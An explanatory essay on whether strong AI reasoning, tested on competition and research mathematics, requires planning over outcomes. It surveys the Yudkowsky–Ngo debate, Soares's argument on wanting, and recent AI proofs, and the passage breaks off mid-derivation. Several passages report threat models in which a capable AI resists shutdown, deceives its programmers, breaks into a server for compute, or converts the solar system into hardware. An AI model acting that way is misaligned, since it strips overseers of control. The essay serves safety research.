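# Research mathematics versus competition problems as a test of whether AI needs agentic planning

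## What does it mean to say that capable thinking needs planning over outcomes?

Some AI risk researchers hold that a machine able to do hard intellectual work must, somewhere in its workings, choose actions by predicting their results and steering towards the ones it prefers. This is the consequentialism claim, which is separate from the ethical theory that judges acts by their consequences. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critics reply that a system might excel at science or engineering while aiming only to answer the question it has been given.

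Mathematics has become a test case because a proof can be worked out on paper, without dealing with unpredictable events in the physical world. If great ability is possible anywhere without planning over outcomes in the world, it should be possible there. AI systems solved competition problems first, then open research problems, and by late 2026 some of the most famous ones. Whether that record supports the claim that capable thinking needs planning over outcomes depends on what the claim means, and the two sides have often meant different things by it.

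The answer matters for safety because planning over outcomes may lead to dangerous behaviour. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that the behaviours that most worry safety researchers, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the programmers, have a single source. A system that links actions to results and understands enough about its surroundings will find that these behaviours serve almost any goal. If useful thinking always involves linking actions to results, nobody can build an AI scientist without this hazard; otherwise, a safer approach is possible. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* defends the safer approach against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It grants that their concern has force, but argues that nobody needs to build systems whose long-term goals would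 have to remain good under extreme optimisation.

### Planning, defined

Consequentialist planning means choosing an action because of a forecast of what it will lead to. In decision theory the rule is to choose the action *a* that maximises

Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is a number for how good that outcome is. A chess program might count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A quiet move that wins half the time, draws 40% of the time and loses 10% scores 0.7. A sacrifice that wins 60% of the time and loses 40% scores 0.6, so the program plays the quiet move. If a draw counted as only 0.1, the quiet move would score 0.54 and the program would choose the sacrifice. Ranking win over draw over loss doesn't determine which move is better, so a planner facing uncertainty needs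 numerical values.

Chess programs usually forecast by searching forward from a move to the possible replies, then to the replies to those. In backward chaining, the planner instead starts from checkmate, works out which position would allow it and which move would produce that position, and continues until it reaches a move it can play now. One can build a proof the same way, working back from the theorem to a lemma that would imply it.

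A chess program plans only over the board, while people make plans that cross domains. In Arbital's example, someone chooses a chess move to win a game, and so win a tournament, collect the prize money, rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Planning across domains is what matters for safety.

### The machines in question

A language model is a large neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it writes a continuation. Reinforcement learning is a further kind of training in which the system attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Next-word prediction rewards imitation at every step, whereas a score given only at the end of a long task rewards whatever steps led to a high score.

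Engineers often place a model inside a scaffold, a program that prompts it repeatedly, stores its work, runs checks and decides what happens next. These checks may use a verifier, which is a program, model or person that judges whether a proposed proof or construction is correct. The strictest verifiers in mathematics use Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Formalization means translating a statement or proof into such a language.

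A long-horizon task takes days or longer and requires many steps that depend on earlier ones. An agentic system pursues goals over many steps and adjusts to obstacles with little human direction.

### Behaviour, mechanism and reach

"The system plans" can mean at least three things. It may mean only that the system behaves as if it had a goal. It may mean that the system contains a mechanism that represents possible outcomes and searches among them. Or it may mean that the system has goals about the world outside its task. A theorem prover that planned in this sense would have goals about, for example, how many computers it has.

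A system can act as if it were planning over outcomes without doing so. Arbital describes a program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement. It moves the paddle as if it were trying to win, but it may have no model of what a paddle movement does and may simply repeat what worked before. Similarly, spiders' webs look designed to catch flies, though natural selection produced them without forecasting anything. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. The difference from real planning shows when the environment changes. For example, genes selected for reproduction did not respond when humans invented birth control. A chess program does search over outcomes, but only outcomes on the board.

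A reader of a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, which touched on theorem proving, proposed terms to separate what a system does from how it does it. An "outcome pump" is anything that ends up in a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, which an outside observer can check. A structural consequentialist, somewhere in its workings or its history, holds beliefs, forecasts the effects of actions and chooses among them by preference. Any competent structural consequentialist is an outcome pump, but the converse, that only a planner can be an outcome pump, is disputed. The reader gave fires and black holes as counterexamples, since both bring very different starting conditions to the same end. Nobody can give a fire a new target, though, so perhaps the converse holds only for outcome pumps that can be redirected.

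Yudkowsky replied by setting the structural definition aside. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote. On this view, nearly everything important follows from what a powerful outcome pump accomplishes, however it is built. He allowed that a particular human in particular circumstances might do such work without the dangerous side effects, but he did not expect the same of more general pumps. The reader answered that physics may have developed in the opposite order, with the concept of work emerging from long experience with actual engines. If Yudkowsky is right, a list of what AI systems have proved is already strong evidence, whereas the reader's view requires examining how they proved it.

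### Soares's argument

The fullest short defence of the claim is Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and who asked when the forecasters of goal-seeking machines would admit their mistake. By his own description the post is vague and the point almost a tautology. Laid out in steps, with the third taken from an earlier comment of his, it goes like this:

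1. A system "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. No one would say that a blender wants to blend apples. If it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, the word would start to fit.
2. Long-horizon tasks unfold in a large world that keeps producing surprises.
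3. Nobody can write the whole plan beforehand. A biologist who tried would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and would have to digest each imaginary result as thoroughly as the real ones.
4. So a system that succeeds must meet each surprise as it comes and then turn back towards its target. One that wandered off to a new target at each obstacle would rarely arrive.
5. Turning back towards a target despite obstacles is wanting in the behaviorist sense. Poor performance at long tasks and an apparent lack of desires are therefore one fact, and a machine that began to succeed at long tasks without beginning to show more desires would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise."

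Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target a system pursues need not be the one its makers trained it on or asked for. Early humans looked from the outside as though they wanted to maximise their descendants, but they wanted good meals and admiring friends. An AI may likewise end up with a tangle of goals that only correlated with its training target. By then its builders have a system that can remove obstacles of all kinds, including a person trying to switch it off.

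The numbered steps support only a claim about behaviour; Soares says he is asserting nothing about internal states. The alarming conclusion also needs the claim about mismatched goals. For mathematics, the second step is weaker than it looks, because work on paper doesn't meet the physical obstacles that laboratory work does. Lemmas do fail, though, and a research problem can bring one surprise after another for months.

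### Objections and replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. He suspected that the argument used "want" in two senses. In the first, a model wants X if, when asked how to get X, it suggests good strategies and adapts them to obstacles. Language models already did that in 2023, and a user could change what they "wanted" by changing the prompt. The arguments about AI risk depend on a second sense, in which people cannot control or test for what a model wants. Christiano thought the danger came from training, because a system that gets high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied it. He also objected that models were getting steadily better at longer tasks, so their lack of stubborn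 desires was evidence that should shift people's opinions.

A commenter who sided with Soares replied that the title mentions only wanting, not hidden or uncontrollable wanting. The commenter proposed first establishing that ability and wanting go together, then arguing about whether people can see and control the wants. That is a fair reading of the title, but it removes most of what made the argument frightening, because a want that a user can set and inspect is hardly the kind of hazard Soares describes at the end of his post.

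Other critics argued that proposing a plan differs from wanting its result, since a person can work out how to destroy the world without wishing to do so. The reply was that such a person still wants something, if only to answer the question, and that Soares's claim is that long-range competence requires some wants. An engineer might still ask a model, at each moment, which action would best serve some goal X, while the model wants only to give a good answer. One commenter imagined a six-month project in which a human rates every hour's work by how promising it seems. Training on those ratings might yield a system that aims at the next rating and not at the result in month six. Soares had argued in an earlier discussion that a question-answerer that receives fresh observations and returns the next move is doing the real-time reasoning itself, and that calling it an oracle only makes people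 feel safer. His argument shows that the planning ability is in the question-answerer, but not whether that ability comes with a lasting aim.

A further objection separates planning from design. Carrying out a project in a changing world clearly requires recovering from setbacks, but a model might design a rocket in one pass, the way it answers an ordinary question, and leave people to find the flaws and rewrite the specification. The commenter who raised this objection also gave what he took to be Yudkowsky's response, that hard design requires trying an idea, seeing it fail and trying again, and that this tinkering is already long-term planning on a small scale. This part of the dispute bears most directly on mathematics. If following a failed proof attempt with a better one counts as removing an obstacle, every research mathematician is a planner in this sense, and so is any program that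 does the same job. But if a large enough network can find the proof without trial and error, the inference from capable thinking to planning fails.

One commenter asked for predictions that would distinguish Soares's theory from its rivals, and offered his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If AI could do this, he gave an 85% chance that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4", OpenAI's model at the time, could do it. A defender of the theory replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means, and that science was many insights away from a definition. The commenter thought it would be enough to have human judges or a poll of researchers settle the bet. Soares had elsewhere suggested training a model only on text up to 1990 and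 seeing whether it comes up with certain later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should aim for. That would be a useful test of deep original thought, but passing it would not show whether the model wanted anything.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, reviewed the post in December 2024 and voted against including it in a collection of the year's best. He accepted its main insight, that investors who complain that AI can't run a company by itself and optimists who are relieved that it has no ambitions are responding to the same limitation. But he said Soares had not discussed three possible ways to avoid betrayal by AI. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goals. Its desires might be designed so that betrayal never appeals to it in new situations. Or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long-range goals on their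 own.

### Memorised plans and new ones

An unfinished dialogue between Gillen and mattmacdermott, two participants in an alignment forum, describes planning as a spectrum, whereas much of this argument treats it as something a system either has or lacks. The spectrum runs from a program that repeats a memorised sequence of actions to one that chooses every action on the spot by reasoning back from a target outcome. Systems in between have memorised patterns, and more abstract patterns apply to a wider range of new situations.

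The two agree that an AI able to finish a six-month machine-learning project must set objectives, break them down and revise them. They disagree about whether such an AI would also break into a server if it ran short of computing power. Gillen thinks the work itself instils this tendency, because research constantly requires noticing a gap in one's knowledge or resources, working out how to fill it, and continuing. On this view, a system that has practised this in thousands of settings has learned it too well to stop in a new one. Gillen adds that any truly novel project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the break-in does.

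Mattmacdermott doubts that competence moves a system towards the planning end at all. AI often improves by storing more useful computation. A chess program that has learned to judge positions well beats one that relies on crude rules, though both search in the same way. Breadth of knowledge may also vary separately from breadth of planning, so a system could know how to break into a server but never use that knowledge when it plans. However, Mattmacdermott admitted to having no refutation of the ten-parts argument. Gillen conceded that he could not define "different" precisely, so the count of ten rests on intuition.

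An open mathematical problem seems a good test of this, because no one can have memorised its solution. But a solution may be a new combination of entirely familiar pieces, and the spectrum has no rule for how new the combination must be to count as planning.

### The missing proof

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has complained that pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument for definitive proof. At least one supporter of the consequentialism claim has conceded that its strong form is unproven and that Amodei is reasonable to want a proof.

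The nearest formal question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. *Agent structure problem*, a short research note, calls the positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture". A companion note, *Behavior versus structure*, argues that structure matters because good behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas an agent-like mechanism would. An obvious counterexample to the conjecture is a giant table listing the right action for every situation, which acts like an agent but plans nothing. Scott Garrabrant, who posed the question in 2019, replied that producing such a table might itself take an agent, so his version of the conjecture places the agent-like architecture in the program, in its history, or in whatever process selected it. A mathematical AI could therefore satisfy his version merely because human planners wrote the text it learned from. The project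 behind *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* was too short to find and prove a formal version of the conjecture.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a certain class of agents must have learned an accurate predictive model of their environment, which is P(*o* | *a*) in the formula above. These agents are given goals, such as steering their surroundings into a particular state, and fall short of the best possible performance by no more than a fixed margin across a varied enough set of goals. An observer can recover the model from the agent's choices. Because the goals come from outside the agent, the theorem cannot show that a capable system has a U of its own, or that it searches.

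*World Models in Pieces* (2026) has since narrowed even the claim about models. According to the paper, performance guarantees across all goals are generically unattainable once the environment is much larger than the agent. Good results on a small set of goals certify the agent's model only for the transitions that matter to those goals. Nothing follows about the other transitions, since a failure there could come from a faulty model or from bad planning.

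## What did the two sides predict about AI and mathematics?

Nobody has proved whether capable thinking needs planning, but people on both sides predicted how AI would do in mathematics. The fullest record of their predictions is a series of text conversations between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2021, which Nate Soares moderated. When the conversations began on 5 September, their usual example of a capable AI was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which could reason a little but did not stay coherent over long texts.

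Yudkowsky and Ngo were debating more than mathematics. Yudkowsky thought humanity would survive only if the first group with advanced AI used it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Ngo hoped that AIs could do such work while being much less agentic than people, and he started with theorem proving because it seemed the clearest case. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one argument from the exchange as his main one, because he chooses which arguments to stress based on what the other person doubts.

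### Ngo's theorem prover

Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems on request, perhaps by having one system set problems and another try to solve them. He expected the solver could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world. It would understand mathematics more deeply than people do, rather than rely on memorised tricks, and might understand nothing else.

Ngo's reasons came mostly from comparing AI with humans. Human ancestors had to move around all day to survive, and children inherit so little of their parents' knowledge through genes that they have to rediscover it. Ngo thought both facts had made people more agentic, and neither applies to a neural network that trains on mathematics. GPT-3 could already do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Mathematics also seemed to him much closer to pattern recognition than running a company is,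 because a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

Ngo used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. A program that worked on one theorem for a month would be agentic in the engineer's sense but might have no large-scale motivations. Ngo also said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models could learn to reason only after training on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems falls somewhere between such training and GPT-3's training on text.

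### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky criticized Ngo's reasoning but accepted much of his conclusion. He said human mathematics is "very much about goals" because people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to the one they want. In his view, an AI mathematician built around something like GPT-3 would still need an outer framework to direct its search. His model was AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. In AlphaZero, a neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, while a separate search procedure selects which lines to explore. In a theorem prover, the network would suggest the next step and the search would select which unfinished proof to extend.

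Yudkowsky then allowed that such a framework might be powerful enough without being reflective, meaning without reasoning about itself. So it could be much easier to build an AI mathematician that was superhuman at formal theorem proving but not agentic. He added that this might turn out to be wrong, but that his model of intelligence didn't require it to be. He was talking only about formal proofs, which are machine-readable and which nobody has to explain to a human. He said that if such a proof could save the world by itself, he would switch to that research at once.

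Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a hypothetical in which aliens offer a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a* + *b* = *c*. He thought a "shallow mind" might manage it by playing against itself to learn huge numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but the width of its memory and the depth of its search might make up for that. He called this route plausible but not certain for a theorem only mildly out of human reach.

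Yudkowsky denied that a safe theorem prover would reveal much about more useful machines. People prove theorems with abilities they also use to chip handaxes and deal with one another. He argued that anyone who understood those abilities would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems could spread to toolmaking and manipulation. He compared this to a system trained to drive red cars, which would very nearly be able to drive blue ones.

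However, Yudkowsky admitted that he had had little luck explaining what the shared abilities are. Ngo pointed out that ignorance also tends to make people lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky conceded that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Another weakness of the handaxe argument is that evolution never selected humans for proving theorems, so they had to do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, whereas an AI can train on mathematics directly.

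Yudkowsky also thought that sufficiently superhuman ability at almost any task was liable to generalise to taking over the world. He thought this would plausibly take a higher level of ability with theorem proving, especially if engineers kept the search separate from the network that recognises patterns. In his view, an AI at the level of a "village idiot" that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

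Three days later, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what makes a planner dangerous. Ngo described a system that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan. In his view, it does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose its answers to achieve anything. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he said it would become the dangerous kind, without any internal change, if it were given a description of the actual world. A pure theorem prover is a planner of this hypothetical sort, and it would be hard to switch this way, because someone would first have to express the world as a theorem. A prompt might be enough to switch a language model that proves theorems and also reads English.

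### The Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world

Ngo himself misread Yudkowsky's position within three weeks. In a write-up of 25 September, which both men then annotated, Ngo noted that AIs far less general than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding. He predicted that this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at theorem proving, programming and many types of scientific research, and said Yudkowsky seemed not to expect this. Yudkowsky commented "Eh?" and wrote that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends." The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was then among the most famous open problems in mathematics. He was less ready to accept an AI designing nanomachinery (working machines on the scale of molecules) before then, which he called a different order of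 problem. He did not say how an AI that proved the hypothesis would work.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again that autumn, they nearly agreed. Ngo predicted that mathematics is like Go "and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected it to need new techniques. Yudkowsky also had the sense that mathematics is shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and he noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. He said he would be astonished if keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics proved harder than inventing nanotechnology. Ngo remarked that they weren't finding strong disagreements.

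Neither of them had a way to measure depth, though. Yudkowsky noted that AI tends to master a task surprisingly early when the task needs shallower thought than people had supposed. Many people had expected Go to require deep thought. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, probably did think more deeply than the chess computer Deep Blue, but by less than the writer Douglas Hofstadter had expected. If every success lowers the estimate of how deep the task was, no success can count against the theory. Yudkowsky also thought it very unlikely, though he couldn't absolutely rule it out, that there could be a skilled scientist that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Its discoveries might look no different from a deep thinker's.

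### Why science looked harder to make safe

In their first conversation, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he considered scientific problems much thornier than theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. This difference matters for safety because a system rewarded for a person's approval can gain from influencing that person, whereas a proof checker has no opinions to influence.

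Ngo's second guess was that science takes a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky put it differently, saying that the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and so has to model the world at all. He added that science also involves experiments. Designing one is consequentialist planning in the full sense, because the scientist searches for a setup whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. For example, a chemist who suspects that a reaction needs oxygen runs it in a sealed flask without any, because the rival hypotheses predict different results there.

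Ngo replied that modelling the world comes in degrees, from physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics to people running around in physical bodies. A file of results from a particle collider is very different from a live camera feed. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that an AI that only analysed data it had not helped produce would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but he could think of no pivotal act that needed only that ability. He also warned that mathematics may be less separate from modelling the world than it looks. Scientists infer hidden causes from what they observe, and human mathematics involves something similar, perhaps inextricably. For example, a mathematician might compute a hundred cases and guess the rule behind them.

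An open problem with a formal statement seems to avoid all three difficulties, since it needs no experiment and no model of the physical world, and it needs a human judge only if the proof is written in ordinary prose.

### An agent that loses the thread

Ngo hoped AI could do science safely partly because it might be unable to work over long periods. He pictured an agent that had trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days and was very good at finding patterns in the data. If it ran for a week or a month, it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 did. In his view, long-term memory is a specific skill, and an AI that never trained on it won't have it, however well it reasons in the short term.

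Yudkowsky considered limiting an AI's attention span one of the obvious ways to reduce danger, but he didn't think such tactics would make the problem safe, even together. Traces of past events can leak into what the system is currently reading, and a system can learn to handle longer spans than it trained on. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had trained on about 380 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time and then coped with about 4,000. He wouldn't be surprised by another tenfold increase. Ngo would be a little surprised, but assumed it would happen eventually. An agent trained on one-day projects would need only a thirtyfold increase to handle month-long ones. Time may not behave like tokens, but if it does, Ngo's own estimate implies that his safeguard would be temporary.

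In his write-up, Ngo attributed most of the risk of catastrophe to open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He distinguished this from training on text and from rewards for bounded tasks. He thought disaster from open-ended training was a long way off, because feedback from long projects arrives slowly and rich artificial environments would be hard to create. Yudkowsky disagreed that the environments would be hard to make, arguing that posing a hard problem takes less effort than solving it. Mathematics is an extreme example, since a conjecture that fits on one line can go unsolved for a century. An open problem does not fit neatly into Ngo's categories, because it has a fixed statement and a definite end, like a bounded task, but may take months to solve.

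### From chess to the galaxy

The argument resumed in the comments on Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post that tries to restate Yudkowsky's view through a conversation with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. In the post's example, someone asks a question-answering AI for a plan to cure cancer. Most plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of acquiring power conflict with human values. The difficulty therefore lies in searching for a good plan, even if the AI never carries it out.

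Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and seeing whether the argument still held. His list, which includes the original, runs roughly from easy to hard:

1. Beating a chess grandmaster
2. Writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
3. Solving the Riemann hypothesis
4. Founding a company worth a billion dollars
5. Curing cancer
6. Founding a company worth ten trillion dollars
7. Taking over the United States
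8. Solving the alignment problem
9. Taking over the galaxy

Ngo wrote that an argument with the same structure plainly fails for chess and very likely fails for poetry, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it holds for the galaxy. Anyone who makes the argument about cancer then has to explain what changes between the tasks where it fails and cancer. Ngo also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous tasks seemed to put most people on one side and Einstein on the other.

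One commenter answered that safety mostly depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is tricky but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is tricky and entangled with the world, so it would probably require a dangerous system. The commenter gave no general rule for weighing difficulty against isolation. Another reader asked why danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky.

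How isolated a problem is also depends on the solver. One commenter observed that a capable person who had to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study the game. A powerful general AI might likewise gather resources before working on the Riemann hypothesis. This worry is old. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to find the proof, an idea that may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

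Ngo replied that a highly agentic AI would misbehave on almost any task, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be. He pointed out that humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might have the opposite strengths. A reader objected that the order might reflect people's interests rather than their abilities.

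Another commenter attributed the safety of chess and mathematics to the form of the answer. People can restrict a system's output to legal moves or proofs, and check it without carrying out a plan in the world. This explains the difference between chess and company-building better than difficulty does. By the same reasoning, a prover with internet access is less isolated than the problem it is working on.

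### The predictions side by side

Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky discussed competition problems in these exchanges, but the problems came up that year in Yudkowsky's separate argument with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance. In that argument, quick success at the International Mathematical Olympiad counted as a sign in Yudkowsky's favour. The mathematician Daniel Litt later reported in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every leading model had won gold at the latest Olympiad. This result is evidence about the speed of progress but provides hardly any about agency, because Ngo and Yudkowsky had both already allowed for superhuman provers that were not agentic.

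Yudkowsky and Ngo differed more over scientific discovery. Yudkowsky listed steps he thought shallow systems would struggle with, including finding new ways to represent a question and working out which questions to ask. Ngo contrasted two pictures of discovery. In one, scientists pursue hypotheses and tests in a very goal-directed way. In the other, insights come in flashes from pattern matching that has little connection with their consequences in the world. Yudkowsky called the first picture true and the second false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who are already looking in the right sort of place, with intuitions trained by past failures. Ngo thought the first picture was probably more accurate for human scientists, but suspected this might be because evolution had done so little to adapt humans to science.

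The strong form of the consequentialism claim implies the same answer in every row below, but Yudkowsky's own answers vary. The entries for competition problems and for choosing mathematical questions are inferences from what the two sides said about related tasks.

| Task | Yudkowsky's position in 2021 | Ngo's position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | Shallow patterns plus a directed search could be enough | Pattern recognition could be enough, with no goals about the world |
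| Given open problems | The work involves goals and subgoals, but a superhuman formal prover might not be agentic | AI can go far beyond human level without goals about the world |
| Choosing questions | Needs deep thought, which is likely to generalise beyond mathematics | Might come from trained insight with little agency, though he was uncertain |
| Experimental science | Needs a model of the world and planning over outcomes, so it is more dangerous than mathematics | AI can do many kinds of research before it is strongly agentic, and may lose coherence over weeks |

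## How does research differ from a competition problem?

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, get three problems on each of two days and have four and a half hours for each set. The people who set the problems have already done four jobs for them:

- They chose the question.
- They stated it precisely, often in a form that gives away the answer ("Prove that...").
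- They made sure that a solution exists, and that a strong student can find it within hours using known methods.
- They decided how to grade it, at seven points a problem, with a solution at hand for comparison.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

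A researcher has to do these jobs personally or find someone who has done them. They matter to the consequentialism claim only if they require planning. Signs of planning would include dividing effort among approaches, deciding when to give up, and running a test case for what it would reveal, since each depends on predicting what an action will lead to. Contestants plan a little too, because they have to split their time among three problems. But some of the setter's work may require only more knowledge or more attempts.

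### Choosing and stating the question

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) calls contest questions "an artificial domain". It divides research into choosing questions, developing theories, and finding and proving answers. A contest covers only the last. The paper's example is the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman proved it only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about such shapes and Richard Hamilton had invented a new way to describe how they change.

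Choosing a research question looks like planning, because a mathematician guesses what an answer would make possible and how long it would take to find. Attempting many problems can partly replace this judgement, since a system that tries every problem on a list does not have to predict which ones it can solve. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems to produce the 722 manuscripts it released in October 2026.

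People still write the lists of open problems and decide which ones matter. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the questions Paul Erdős posed and labels a problem "open" if Bloom knows of no solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 problems that Bloom chose from the 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty.

A correct proof can be worthless if the problem is misstated. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on 700 Erdős problems that the catalogue listed as open. Aletheia produced 63 technically correct answers, but 50 of them relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. For problem 75, Erdős's own published wording was flawed, and the agent solved a non-trivial problem that he had not meant to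 pose.

Repairing a statement mostly takes knowledge of the field and its conventions. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which presents an AI agent for open problems, gives part of this job to a model. Without trying to solve the problem, the model must check that the statement makes sense, search the literature, run a small computation where useful, and report whether the problem is much easier or harder than it appears. The model runs the computation to learn more about the problem, but the designers had already judged such tests to be useful, so it may only be following a routine.

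### No promise of a solution

The setters of a competition problem guarantee that it has a solution, and the intended one is short, so contestants can drop an approach that seems to need forty pages or an unfamiliar theory. Liu points out that a research problem may have no solution at all, or none that existing methods can reach. It may even be impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms of mathematics. A researcher therefore has to divide effort between proving a conjecture and looking for a counterexample, with no set time limit.

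More search helps only up to a point. A proof with six stages and ten plausible continuations at each has a million complete routes, but a solver who recognises the right continuation at every stage examines only sixty options. The solver might recognise it by forecasting where each route leads, or by trained intuition like that of AlphaZero's network. Liu adds that a technique that solved one research problem often fails on the next. The solver is then short of ideas, and planning does not obviously supply them.

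Deciding when to give up is harder to replace with search. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha et al., 2026) describes a project from the summer of 2026 in which an AI system tried to lower the upper bound on the Grothendieck constant. This constant measures how far a fast approximate method can overshoot the true answer to a certain hard optimisation problem, and mathematicians know only that it lies between two bounds. As the system tried new constructions, it repeatedly found that suppressing the unwanted terms in a formula also weakened the leading one. It recorded this trade-off and went on looking for constructions.

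The human operators ordered a change of direction. They suspected that no construction could escape the trade-off and saw that proving this would raise the lower bound. The system then found a proof, which raised the bound from about 1.677 to about 1.714. Li and colleagues conclude that the system was strong at technical execution but much less reliable at research judgement.

The operators had judged what the failures meant and how valuable an explanation of them would be. They relied partly on knowledge of an existing theorem that tied the constructions to the constant's true value. Engineers can also write some of this judgment down as a procedure. Liu describes Rethlas, a proving agent whose instruction files cover constructing toy examples, proposing subgoals and, when every plan has failed, extracting the common obstruction to guide the next plans. With an instruction like that, the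 Grothendieck system might have looked for the obstruction, but the instruction would not have included the judgment that the obstruction was more valuable than another construction.

### No answer key

An olympiad grader can compare an answer with a known solution. In research, someone has to find out whether a proof is correct, whether it answers the intended question and whether it is new. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a formal check, such as Lean provides, establishes only correctness. The other two checks take mostly reading and expertise, and Feng and colleagues spent longer on them than on any other step.

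Partial results are harder to judge in research. A lemma is often valuable for what it will later help to prove, so deciding whether to work on it and how carefully to check it requires a forecast. Suppose a lemma has a 5% chance of being wrong and forty days of work will depend on it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 days, so a reliable check that takes one day is worth doing. In the Grothendieck project, the system recorded a better upper bound in its 44th session, but the project later withdrew the bound because machine testing found no support for it.

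Rethlas checks everything, so it doesn't have to predict which lemmas are risky, though this takes more computing. A separate verifier reads each draft, and the loop repeats until the verifier reports no critical errors or gaps.

### Erdős problem 397

The central binomial coefficient *c*(*n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. The first four are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős problem 397 is the question of whether there are only finitely many equalities between a product of some of these numbers and a product of others, with no number used twice.

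In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, pasted the problem into ChatGPT and had a full solution 15 minutes later, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* called the result the "first verified disproof". Aletheia had found the same family of equalities in December.

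The solution uses the ratio between neighbouring coefficients:

*c*(*n*) / *c*(*n* − 1) = 4 − 2/*n*

1. Take a whole number *k* of at least 3 and form the product *c*(*k*) · *c*(2*k* − 2) on one side and *c*(*k* − 1) · *c*(2*k*) on the other.
2. These are unequal. To balance them, the first side needs an extra factor, which works out as 4 − 1/(2*k* − 1)².
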